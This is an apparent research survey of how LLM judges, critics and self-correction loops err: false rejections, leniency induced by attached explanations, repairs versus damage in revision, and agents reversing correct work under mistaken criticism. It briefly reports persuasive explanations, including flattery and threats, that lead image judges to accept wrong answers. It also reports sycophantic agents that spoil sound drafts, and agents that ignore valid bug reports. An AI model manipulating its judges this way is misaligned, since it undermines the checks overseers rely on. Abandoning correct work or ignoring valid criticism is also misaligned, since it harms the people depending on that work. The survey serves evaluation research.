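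The models also caught slightly fewer errors. With the main wording, the history lowered Qwen3.6-35B's false rejection rate by 3.5 points and its catch rate by 1.6 points, compared with no history. If half of the solutions are flawed, that is an improvement only if a missed error is less than about 2.2 times as bad as a false rejection. The tradeoff was better for Ministral 3 14B, where the rates fell by 6.5 and 1.2 points and the limit is about 5.4 times.

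These sums are valid only if the false rejections were mistakes. A critic can also reject a solution labelled correct because the critic applies a stricter standard of proof or because the benchmark's label is wrong, and then leniency would suppress useful criticism. One of the researchers therefore read 50 of Ministral's false rejections. He judged 41 (82%) simply wrong, 8 strict but defensible, and 1 a likely benchmark error, though no second reader checked his classification. In one of the wrong rejections, Ministral's output first marked a multiplication as correct, then included the objection that "the unit isolation is logically inconsistent". None of the 21 complaints about arithmetic or algebra was defensible, and these two types accounted for 97% of the reduction in Ministral's false rejections. So the history mostly removed worthless objections, at least for this model and this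 wording.

Without any audit history, Ministral rejected 69% of correct solutions, so there were many mistaken objections to remove. The benefit shrinks when a critic starts out more accurate. When the two Qwen models could reason through a solution before answering, they rejected only about 6% of correct solutions. The audit history still lowered that by a little over one percentage point compared with the control, but the average of their success rates on correct and flawed solutions did not detectably improve.

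Not every model responds this way. Mazaheri and Mazaheri excluded two Gemma models in advance because even explicit instructions to be strict or lenient barely changed the models' verdicts. In one of the two, the audit history raised false rejection by 1.6 points.

The result also conflicts with an earlier finding about conversation history. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked 12 models to judge code, forum comments and meals after a run of earlier verdicts. A mostly negative or mostly positive run shifted the next verdict in the same direction by about five points. The shift was about twice as large on items the model was already unsure about, and larger after negative runs than after positive ones. If that pattern held here, an earlier audit that found an error should make the model stricter. On Ministral, however, histories built around a genuinely flawed solution lowered false rejection by 4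 to 6 points more than ordinary histories did.

But only Ministral provides a clean test of this conflict. In the two Qwen models' ordinary histories, nearly nine in ten audits had ended with the verdict "correct", so Temkit's effect would predict leniency there too. His conversations also contained at least five earlier verdicts and no repairs, whereas Mazaheri and Mazaheri used a single audit followed by a repair. When they tested the parts of their history separately, the content of the repair mattered for the Qwen models but not for Ministral, and an audit of flawed work mattered mainly for Ministral, but they name no common mechanism.

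### Explanations that mislead judges of images

Cai and colleagues also studied text attached to the answer, but found that it made judges more lenient, whereas Chen and colleagues had found that it made them more suspicious. Fourteen models judged answers to 180 questions about charts, medical images and pictures that tend to provoke invented details. Of the answers, 96 were wrong and 84 were right. The judges saw the image and the question but no reference answer.

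When the judges saw only the answer, they rejected an average of 42.4% of the wrong answers and 23.3% of the right ones. When they also saw a short explanation arguing that the answer was right, they rejected 29.7% and 12.6%. Step-by-step reasoning and arguments written with 41 persuasion techniques, including flattery and threats, had about the same effect.

The mean criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation. Mean d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, with confidence intervals that all included zero. Accuracy fell only slightly, by less than two points from 58.3%, because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. In the restaurant study, the change in the criterion had lowered accuracy by ten points.

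Judges accepted 36–39% of even the wrong answers they had called "definitely incorrect" once those answers came with an explanation. Knowing the answer did not fully protect them either. On a separate set of 70 easier questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, but persuasive explanations still lowered the share of deliberately wrong answers they caught from 84% to 77%. The shift was largest in open-weight models. Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with an explanation than without one.

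Telling the judges to be conservative about accepting answers helped on average, but the effect varied by model. It raised Gemma 3 12B's catch rate by 22.7 points and lowered InternVL3.5-8B's by one point.

### What decides the direction

The same model's threshold can move in either direction. Two of these studies used Gemma 3 27B. In one, the fullest account of checking raised its false-rejection rate for restaurants from 37% to 58%. In the other, a plain explanation lowered its false-rejection rate for answers about images from 33.3% to 17.9%.

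A likelier cause is the support the added text gives for the answer. Cai and colleagues also tried generic filler that described careful examination without mentioning anything in the image, and it moved the judges slightly towards rejection, by 0.08. An explanation borrowed from another question moved all 14 judges towards rejection, by 0.95 on average, and raised false rejection by 30.7 points. Only arguments for the particular answer made judges more lenient. The accounts in the restaurant study resemble the filler. They name the restaurant and state that it satisfies each criterion, but they give no reasons and quote no reviews, so the auditor has more claims to check but no added evidence. This would fit all of the results on attached text, but nobody has yet given the same auditors both kinds of text for the same items.

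The judge's strength also matters, since seeing the reasoning behind an answer can make a weaker model more lenient and a stronger one stricter. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested models as judges of 500 answers to factual questions, with and without the reasoning that produced them. The paper reports errors as shares of all answers, so the rates here are recalculated as shares of the wrong or right answers. With the reasoning visible, the small model Qwen3-8B accepted 86% of wrong answers, up from 50%, and rejected 4% of right answers, down from 16%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 8% of wrong answers, down from 29%, but rejected 44% of right answers, up from 9%.

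Tu and colleagues conclude that strong judges can partly use reasoning as evidence, and Claude's accuracy did rise, from 75.8% to 84.0%. But 77% of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its accuracy just by rejecting more of them. Claude's informedness fell from 0.62 to 0.48, so most of its apparent improvement came from a stricter threshold. A judge's strength also doesn't determine whether it becomes stricter or more lenient. When the reasoning came from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, all the judges accepted more answers, and in the restaurant study the weaker auditors were the ones that became stricter.

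Some added text has no measurable effect. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, randomly included or withheld a coding agent's closing message when three models judged its software patches, and detected no change in how often they accepted incorrect patches. Other text may affect judgments by suggesting how common errors are. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text and told them how common each kind was. Most models trained as assistants shifted their answers by more than the stated rate justified. Mazaheri and Mazaheri could not rule out that an earlier audit gives a similar hint.

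The largest gap concerns errors that the auditor cannot see. In every restaurant task, one of the reviews on the screen revealed the flaw. The near-perfect catch rates therefore show that a confident account does not override visible evidence, but the tasks did not test its effect when no such evidence is available.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) shows how much a model's verdict can depend on the tool output it reads. In a historical archive, a search tool reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched and it had fetched only the first 20. Three models each checked 30 false answers that rested on omissions like this one, including the claim that the archive held exactly 20 documents. They accepted the false answers in all 90 verdicts. When the tool's output stated the missing facts, the same models rejected the same answers all 90 times.

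The instruction mattered as well. In a separate test, Jeffries gave the checkers 46 false answers written by agents, along with the missing facts. The checkers still accepted 61% of the answers when he asked whether each was "supported", but none when he asked whether each was correct. Both tests used only false answers, so they don't measure how often the checkers reject correct ones. Jeffries also didn't vary any account of the checking. No experiment has yet given auditors a confident account while withholding the facts they would need to check it. They might still demand proof, as the restaurant auditors did, or they might accept the account as proof.

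## Models that revise their own answers

A developer can create a revision loop with one model by asking it to criticise its own answer and try again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside help, such as test results, a search engine or the correct answer. The loop is easy to build, but it relies on the model to find its own mistakes. Since 2023, researchers have disagreed about whether it does more good than harm.

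### The dispute over early gains

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described the loop in a form that many later studies adopted. Separate prompts have the model write an answer, give feedback on it, and revise it to follow the feedback. The last two steps repeat until a stopping condition is met, and the model needs no extra training. In one task, the model had to write a passage that used all of 20 to 30 given words. The loop raised its coverage score from 44 to 67.

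Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of this gain to a weak first prompt. The first prompt did not clearly require every word to appear, while the feedback prompt had the model check for missing words. With a clearer first prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8 on its first attempt, and the loop then lowered its score to 75.1.

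Other early studies had reported gains on reasoning tasks, but they used the correct answer to decide when to stop the loop. Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without access to the correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | First answer | Loop that stops at the correct answer | Loop without that help, two rounds |
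|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

If revision stops once the answer is correct, the model can't change a right answer to a wrong one. The second term in the net-change formula is then zero, and any repair is a net gain. Even blind guessing would look like self-correction. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that was right 75.8% of the time and then guessed twice among the options it had not yet tried would reach 87.9%, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

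GPT-3.5's score on CommonSenseQA fell 34 points when it revised its answers without being given the correct ones. Several wrong options on that test look plausible, and a request for criticism can push the model towards one of them. The prompt's wording probably contributed. In the worked examples for GPT-3.5, it told the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies there is a fault, much as the request for a fix did in Jin and Chen's code reviews. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct, it had one fewer right answer out of 200 on each test after two rounds, which is no measurable loss. Llama 2, a weaker model, still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K with the same wording.

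Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, replied that self-correction works if the prompt is unbiased and the temperature is zero. They tested four models on six datasets but reported no error bars. These conditions cannot be sufficient, since Huang and colleagues had already tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 under both and found no gain.

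A fair test of critique must also account for the extra computation it uses. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers to GSM8K problems, which raised accuracy from 76.7% for a single answer to 83.0% with nine responses per problem. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### Repairs and damage counted separately

Comparing a model's accuracy before and after revision shows only the difference between the number of wrong answers it corrected and the number of right answers it spoiled. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, counted the two separately for five newer models. One test was SAT, in which a model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a logical formula holds. Finding such a setting can take a long search, but checking one takes a single pass through the clauses.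 The other tests were BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of reasoning tasks, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which are written to be hard for experts.

Each cell gives the share of all items repaired, followed by the share damaged, in per cent.

| Model | SAT | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | HLE, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 / 2.1 | 12.7 / 4.1 | 8.5 / 9.75 | 9.0 / 6.0 |
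| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 / 0 | 9.9 / 6.8 | 12.75 / 13.25 | 11.0 / 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 / 0.4 | 14.1 / 2.4 | 7.0 / 3.25 | 15.0 / 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 / 0.4 | 14.8 / 9.6 | 15.5 / 9.75 | 15.5 / 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro | 3.0 / 0 | 1.8 / 0.4 | 4.0 / 2.9 | 10.6 / 9.3 |

On SAT, Mistral corrected 76 of its 234 answers and made 5 correct ones wrong, which raised its accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%. On multiple-choice BBEH, Claude Haiku corrected 51 of its 400 answers and made 53 correct ones wrong. Revision reversed the result on more than a quarter of the BBEH questions, but a team that saw only Haiku's accuracy, 35.0% before and 34.5% after, might conclude that it did almost nothing.

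These shares understate the risk to an answer that is already right. Haiku started with only 140 right answers on multiple-choice BBEH and changed 38% of them to wrong ones, while it corrected 20% of its wrong answers. At those rates, by the break-even formula, the loop helps only if the model initially gets more than 66% of questions wrong, and Haiku got 65% wrong. On SAT, Mistral changed 6% of its right answers to wrong ones and corrected half of its wrong answers.

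Some of the HLE gains may not reflect better judgement. Haiku changed 17 of its 22 right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose because it also corrected 22 of its 178 wrong answers. Four of the five models started between 9.5% and 16.5%, below the 20% expected from guessing on questions with five options. A model that scores below chance can improve just by replacing its answers at random.

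The same kind of loop tends to lower accuracy when models start out mostly right. In *MatSciBench*, Zhang, Gan and colleagues (2026) gave models college-level problems from materials science textbooks, such as calculating how strong a steel spring must be. Five models that answer without a long stage of internal reasoning solved about two-thirds of the 1,025 problems without images. Each model then looked for mistakes in its answers and revised them. Across all five models, revision spoiled about 10% of the right answers (342) and fixed about 14% of the wrong ones (233), for a net loss of 2.1 percentage points. At those rates, a model would have to get about 42% of problems wrong at first for revision to break even.

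In 69.6% of the answers that went from right to wrong, the model had criticised its solution for a nonexistent fault and then tried to fix it. Needless changes to rounding or precision accounted for another 8.7%. Of the wrong answers that stayed wrong, the model left more than half unchanged and replaced 28.1% with a different wrong answer. The successful revisions mostly corrected formulas, calculations and misunderstood concepts.

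The loss was largest on easy questions, at 2.6 points, compared with 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model is more likely to get easy questions right the first time, which leaves more correct answers for revision to spoil and fewer real errors for it to find.

### Why checkable tasks gain more

Checking a materials science solution takes nearly the same knowledge and care as producing it, so a model that chose the wrong formula may well approve it on review. But a model can check an answer to a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem by testing it against each clause, even if it doesn't know how to find a better one.

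Stav and colleagues tested this idea on the 23 kinds of task in BBEH. They had two other models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, score each kind from 1 to 100 for how easy its answers are to verify and how much reasoning it requires. The average gain from revision correlated with both verifiability (0.65) and reasoning (0.54). Revision gained 7.9 points on sorting words, which scored 74 for verifiability, and lost 4.3 points on recommending films, which scored 8.

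Verifiability alone does not predict the result, however. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on logic puzzles with a verifiability score of only 36 but one of the highest reasoning scores. Performance fell by 2.1 points on questions about geometric shapes, which had a similar verifiability score and also needed a lot of reasoning. The correlation with verifiability was statistically significant for only three of the five individual models.

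The prompts may also explain part of the SAT result. The first prompt asked the model to analyse the formula and give a solution, while the revision prompt told it to check the clauses one by one. Stav and colleagues ensured that the revision prompt added no new facts about the problem, but it did add a better procedure. Huang and colleagues found a similar flaw in the word-coverage test. Putting the same instruction in the first prompt would show how much of the gain depends on revision. Self-criticism worked best on SAT, but it is not needed there in practice because a short program can check an answer without error.

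Some tasks have no clear test of correctness. In the word game Codenames, for example, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku changed its clue in 98.7% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. Such a high rate suggests that the model was not selecting which clues to change. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed 85% of its clues and improved, so frequent revision is a reason to investigate but does not prove harm.

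### When a readable answer counts as a repair

Benchmarks usually grade a model with a program that searches its response for a final answer. If the program finds none, the benchmark marks the response wrong. The model may have solved the problem but reached its length limit before stating the result, or copied a placeholder from the prompt instead of filling it in. If its second response ends with an answer the program can read, the benchmark records a correction, although the model may not have changed its solution.

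To separate these cases, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the change in accuracy into three parts:

change in accuracy = content change + right answers gained by becoming readable − right answers lost by becoming unreadable

The content change counts only the questions where the program could read both responses. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open-weight model, gained 14.5 points from revision on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Content change accounted for less than one of those points, and the program had been unable to read about a fifth of the model's first answers.

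The same problem can produce an apparent loss. Qwen3.5-2B lost 5.3 points on MMLU when the prompts often caused its revised answers to be cut off, but it gained 8.0 points on the same questions with clearer prompts and more space. Most of the difference came from which response the program could read, the original or the revised one.

An answer that becomes readable might also have changed in substance, so Chen, Qu and Wang ran a further test. They kept each response's reasoning fixed and made the model add a final answer from a list of valid ones. In the eight cases where unreadable answers were most common, this closed a median of 71% of the gap between the total change and the content change. The 9B model's gain on MMLU shrank from 14.5 points to 5.3, still well above its content change. Formatting therefore explains most of that gain, but perhaps not all.

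Some effects of revision come from changes to the answers themselves rather than to their formatting. On TriviaQA, a test with short factual answers, the 4B version of Qwen gained three points from such changes. The two smallest models changed many of their readable answers, and in five of six tests those changes did more harm than good.

Formatting explains little of the result in materials science, where Zhang and colleagues attributed only 3.3% of the damage and 3.5% of the repairs to problems with extracting the answer. Making an answer readable by software helps when a system passes its answers to other programs, but a higher length limit or a fixed output format would do that without risking right answers.

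### A self-critic that accepts too much

The models in materials science mostly erred by finding faults that did not exist. Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, found the opposite error in planning. Their main test was Blocksworld, in which a model must list the moves that rearrange stacks of blocks into a required order. The model then checked its own plan. If it judged the plan wrong, it tried again, up to ten times, with the failed plan and the criticism in view.

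The self-critic's most common error was accepting a bad plan, and it very rarely rejected a good one. Self-critique still raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on problems with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when a majority vote among five checks decided the verdict. With a perfect checker in place of the self-critic, the success rate reached 91.5%.

A lenient critic can help this much because accepting a bad plan leaves the system no worse off than having no critic. About half of the first plans were bad, so there was a lot to repair, and the critic seldom rejected good ones. Leniency still limits the gain, because the critic gets another chance to accept a bad plan each time a revision fails. On problems with three to seven blocks, the loop raised success from 57.2% to 79.5%, while a perfect checker would have raised it to 92.7%.

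Most of the gain came from the critic's instructions. The full prompt stated the rules of the game and told the model to take each move in turn, check that the rules allowed it, and write down the resulting position. With this prompt, success on a separate set of 1,000 problems rose from 55.7% to 79.5%. Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the prompt one after another. The final success rate fell to 74.4% without the rules, and to 64.0% without the three-step procedure as well. When the prompt no longer asked for a check of each move, success rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. The loop also used fewer model calls, 3,400 instead of 6,100, because the critic accepted plans sooner.

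Like SAT, Blocksworld has the advantage of an explicit rule for every step, and the researchers used an ordinary program to mark the final plans. They hope self-criticism will be useful for tasks such as planning a holiday, where no such program exists, but their results in ordinary language are weaker. With a simpler critic prompt and only one example to learn from, the loop raised success from 39.2% to 65.0% on problems written in a formal planning language, but only from 20.3% to 29.7% on problems in English.

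### Training a model to criticise itself

If self-correction fails because models criticise their own answers poorly, training might help. In *Double-Checker*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) started with two models that already wrote long chains of reasoning, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. They asked both models to criticise their own solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest. The smaller model never produced an informative critique, and the larger one did so in 8.5% of cases. Revision raised their accuracy by only 1.6 and 0.8 points respectively.

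The researchers then trained both models on 1,730 examples, a mix of ordinary solutions and solutions with critiques. A stronger model wrote the critiques after being told whether each solution was right. Examples with wrong solutions also included a revision, and the researchers kept only those whose revision reached the correct answer. The training therefore showed the models when to accept a solution as well as how to repair one. In use, the model stops revising as soon as it judges its answer correct.

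After training, the smaller model scored 57.3% on the 2024 AIME problems without revision, 62.7% after one round and about 66% after three. The larger model rose from 77.7% to 79.8% in one round and then stopped improving. It had scored 72.1% before training, so most of its total gain came from better first answers, and learning to criticise may have improved its problem-solving more than its ability to revise.

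The gains are also smaller than the paper's summary suggests. The summary gives a range of 4.4 to 18.2 points on AIME, but the largest gain in the paper's results is 14.2 points, from 54.4% to 68.6% for the larger model on the 2025 problems. On GPQA, a science test with four options per question, the smaller model started at 20.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing. That suggests many of its answers were unfinished or unreadable, so some of its rise to 44.4% may come from fixing the format of its answers.

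Xu and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results do not show whether training changes the balance between repairing wrong answers and damaging right ones. The smaller model's gain of 5.4 points in its first round could come from 6 points of repairs and almost no damage, which would mean the model has learned to leave right answers alone. It could also come from 15 points of repairs and nearly 10 of damage, in which case the model would start to lose accuracy on easier problems.

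## The same solutions judged by different reviewers

When a model revises its own answers, the result depends on how well it judges them and how readily it changes them. Tanveer separated the two by giving the same solutions to different reviewers. The author model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, attempted 100 competition math problems from the Omni-MATH collection and got 52 right. Three models then reviewed the solutions: Gemini itself, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Each rejection led to one revision. All the answers were numbers, so a program could grade them.

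| | No review | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | – | 41 (85%) | 27 (56%) | 2 (4%) |
| Right answers rejected, of 52 | – | 18 (35%) | 1 (2%) | 0 |
| Repair (wrong to right) | – | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage (right to wrong) | – | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscorrection (wrong to wrong) | – | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Rejected but unchanged, wrong | – | 9 | 3 | 2 |
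| Rejected but unchanged, right | – | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Right answers at the end | 52 | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Tokens (units of text) per problem | 668 | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

Self-review caught the most errors, but the author model then corrected only 19% of its wrong answers and made 6% of its right ones wrong. The net gain of six answers is not statistically significant (p = 0.146). At those rates, self-review would lose more answers than it gained if the author model failed on fewer than about 24% of problems. With gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, the author model corrected 25% of its wrong answers and made none of its right ones wrong, a significant gain (p = 0.0005). Using Llama as the reviewer doubled the cost and changed nothing. In one case, Llama restated a solution's steps approvingly and endorsed its answer of 6, when the right answer was 133.

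Which of the two useful reviewers is better depends on what happens after a rejection. If rejected answers were withheld, self-review would block 14 more wrong answers than gpt-oss-20b, but also 17 more right ones. It would therefore be the better choice if letting a wrong answer through did more than 1.2 times as much harm as blocking a right one. The two have almost the same informedness, 0.51 and 0.54. In the revision loop, however, the 14 extra wrong answers that self-review caught led to no extra repairs.

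Part of that difference may be luck. When the author model changed a wrong answer, it reached the right one in 12 of 24 cases after criticism from gpt-oss-20b and in 9 of 32 after its own criticism. Tanveer tested a similar comparison and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.096). The experiment also never had the author model try again without criticism, so some repairs may come from the second attempt alone. Reviewing with gpt-oss-20b used about as many tokens as solving each problem five times, which would have been enough for a majority vote.

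### How low uptake hides a bad reviewer

Self-review damaged only three answers because the author model usually kept its right answer when its own review wrongly rejected it. It returned the same answer after 15 of the 18 false rejections and a wrong one after the other three. In one of those three, the review used a theorem about circles to conclude that the right answer, 17, was too high, and the author model changed it to 7.

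If the author model had acted on all 18 false rejections and broken those answers, it would have finished with 52 + 9 − 18 = 43 right, nine fewer than with no review. Tanveer offers this as a bound on the hidden harm, not a prediction. The calculation leaves out the nine valid rejections that the author model also did not act on. If it had acted on those and repaired the answers at its usual rate, it would have gained two or three, for a total of about 45 or 46. Acting on every rejection from gpt-oss-20b would have put only one right answer at risk.

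Tanveer calls the author model's reluctance to change its answers "revision inertia", but it was selective. Of the answers rejected in self-review, the model changed 78% of the wrong ones and 17% of the right ones. It may have solved the problems again, which would tend to reproduce answers it could reliably reach and often change ones it had guessed. In that case, the author model's skill at mathematics protects right answers from mistaken rejections, and a team that switched to a more compliant author model could lose that protection even with the same reviewer.

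*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a study of chemistry models, shows that complying with criticism can introduce errors. When told that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was, the model abandoned 22–32% of its right answers and corrected only about 6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, criticizing every answer would help only if the model got more than roughly 80% of problems wrong to begin with.

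### How far the pilot reaches

Tanveer describes the experiment as a controlled pilot, with one author model, one prompt for reviewers and one round of revision. Final accuracy was 58% with self-review and 64% with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.238). The evidence for a difference in false rejections is much stronger, since self-review rejected 17 correct answers that gpt-oss-20b accepted, while gpt-oss-20b rejected none that self-review accepted.

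Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution to stay within a provider's usage limits, so missing steps may have made some sound solutions look unjustified. Tanveer also counted the 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews that were unreadable as acceptances. This can only have lowered its catch rate, as Tanveer notes, but it could also have hidden a false rejection or two. The paper's title attributes the results to the reviewer's capability, but the three reviewers also differ in developer and training, and with only one model of each kind, we cannot tell which of these mattered.

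Larger comparisons also find that a reviewer from another model family tends to be more useful, but in them self-review was too lenient, whereas Gemini's was too harsh. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and found that models better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from others in their family. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of questions about medical images, had six models judge their own and one another's wrong answers without knowing which model wrote them. It reports that models were more likely to accept their own. A developer therefore can't assume that self-review will err in a particular direction.

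Lu and colleagues score a reviewer by how much more accurate the accepted solutions are than the full set. This suits a system that discards rejected solutions and generates new ones until the reviewer accepts one. By that measure, self-review scores higher in Tanveer's data, where 83% of the solutions it accepted were right, compared with 71% for gpt-oss-20b. A harsh reviewer can be useful if the system makes a fresh attempt after each rejection, but it can waste effort if the system revises the solution based on bad advice.

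### When good criticism goes unused

When AI systems rarely act on a reviewer's criticism, valid criticism also has little effect. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of organising copies of gpt-oss-120b on 4,181 Omni-MATH problems. One was a pipeline in which one copy planned, one solved and one reviewed. The other was a group of three copies that discussed a shared answer and all had to approve it before submission.

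The pipeline's reviewer was right in 86% of its warnings, compared with 64% in the group. But when a criticism was useful, the pipeline changed its answer only 33.6% of the time, compared with 93.5% for the group. Criticism led to a repair in 5.1% of cases in the pipeline and 28.6% in the group, and the group got more problems right on its first submission (78.6% to 72.8%). When the reviewer wrongly objected to a right answer, the pipeline kept the answer 92% of the time and the group 71%. By acting on criticism more often, the group therefore accepted some bad criticism but much more good criticism. The group also used about 50% more tokens, and the two designs differ in too many ways to attribute its better results to this responsiveness alone.

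Yang and colleagues then tried to raise the pipeline's uptake. Requiring the solver to acknowledge each criticism lowered uptake to 17.5%, and final accuracy, which includes retries after a failed submission, fell from 85.2% to 82.5%. The solver could acknowledge a criticism without changing its answer. Placing the criticism directly in the solver's working text raised final accuracy to 86.3%, which they present as partial support for more direct feedback. But uptake was 22.7%, below the original pipeline's, so higher uptake cannot explain the gain.

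Models differ widely in how readily they adopt other models' answers. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) showed four small models the answers of six simulated peers, without reasons. When all six peers were wrong, Gemma 2 9B gave up 18% of its right answers, and when all six were right, it corrected 5% of its wrong ones. For Qwen2.5 7B the figures were 96% and 98%. If Gemma were revising the answers, a bad reviewer would seem to do little harm and a good one would seem to help little, while Qwen's results would depend almost entirely on the reviewer.

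Better criticism does not fully overcome this resistance. In *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model that wrote the feedback had the correct answer, and the solver had up to ten attempts. On problems from AIME, the American mathematics contest, even the best solvers finished 15–25% below the accuracy they would have reached if they had used all the feedback.

### Changed answers that stay wrong

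An author model can also act on criticism and still end up wrong. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) tracked answers through self-correction and debates among three copies of a model. In 14 combinations of model, benchmark and method, the share of changed answers that were wrong after the change ranged from 53% to 94%. Tanveer cites this as the failure rate after a flagged error, but in the paper a "detection" is any change of answer, whether or not a reviewer found a fault. The comparable shares in Tanveer's experiment are 74% for self-review (26 of 35 changes) and 50% for gpt-oss-20b (12 of 24).

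Most of a loop's changes can end in wrong answers without lowering accuracy, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves accuracy unchanged. When copies of GPT-4.1 debated AIME problems, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, yet accuracy rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Nilayam and colleagues suggest that a majority vote among the copies explains much of this gain. They also argue that more rounds cannot improve expected accuracy while most changes end in a wrong answer. That does not follow, because accuracy improves whenever more wrong answers are corrected than right answers are lost.

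The paper's figure for damage, under 2% of changes, cannot be true of every combination. On GPQA, the science test, GPT-4.1 changed 126 answers during self-correction and 43 of them ended up right, but its accuracy still fell by two points. It must therefore have changed dozens of right answers to wrong ones.

### Recording the checks before the complaint

Training an author model to resist criticism can also make it ignore evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to keep its correct answers when a user objected without giving evidence. On a fact-checking test, the trained model abandoned correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its wrong answers about 50 points less often when the user supplied real evidence. The same training improved both behaviours on a trivia test, so the trade-off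 is common but not inevitable.

Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tried to make agents act on valid criticism and resist mistaken criticism without training them. Bui calls it a false reversal when an agent breaks correct work in response to mistaken criticism, and a missed correction when it leaves a fault in place despite valid criticism. Before reading the user's reply, the agent writes a Claim Checklist of the main claims its work rests on, the evidence for each, and its confidence in each from 0 to 1. If the complaint is vague and the agent's confidence in the claim is at least 0.5, it keeps the work and asks what failed. If the complaint is specific, it runs a check and changes the work only if the check finds an error. If its confidence is lower, it fixes the claim, or asks a question if the complaint could refer to several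 claims.

In one session, the agent wrote code that passed all 153 tests, but a simulated user said it did not "seem right" and asked for it again. Without the checklist, the agent rewrote the code and broke three tests. With the checklist, the agent left the code alone, explained how it worked and asked which case needed changing.

Bui measured both errors in five Gemini models working on reports and calculations. Mistaken criticism led the agents to spoil 41 of 75 sound drafts (54.7%) without a checklist and 9 of 75 (12.0%) when they wrote one before reading the criticism. After valid criticism, they fixed 24 of 25 flawed drafts without the checklist and 23 of 25 with it. The checklist therefore prevented 32 false reversals but led to one more missed correction. The timing mattered, because agents who wrote the same checklist after reading the criticism still spoiled 45.3% of the sound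 drafts.

A simpler instruction may achieve much of this. In a separate run of the same test, agents with no special instruction spoiled 35 of 75 sound drafts. Agents told only to stand firm unless the user gave new evidence spoiled four, and those with the checklist spoiled none. On 476 hints about hard exam questions, half of them valid, balanced accuracy with the checklist was 6 to 7 points higher than with no instruction, but only 0.2 to 3 points higher than with the simpler instruction.

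The downside was greater in a test on finished code. A simulated reviewer challenged one requirement, and hidden tests showed whether the complaint was valid. The table gives the percentages without the checklist, then with it.

| Model | False reversals after mistaken complaints | Valid reports that led to no edit | Tasks passed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 21.2 / 9.1 | 55.3 / 71.1 | 3.6 / 7.3 |
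| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.0 / 9.4 | 0 / 11.8 | 28.2 / 33.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 9.1 / 4.3 | 0 / 21.4 | 40.7 / 32.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7 / 0 | 16.7 / 38.5 | 13.5 / 26.4 |

All four models broke less working code and ignored more valid bug reports. Three of them passed more tasks in the end, but Gemini 3.6 Flash passed fewer. The groups are small, with 12 to 38 valid reports for each model and method.

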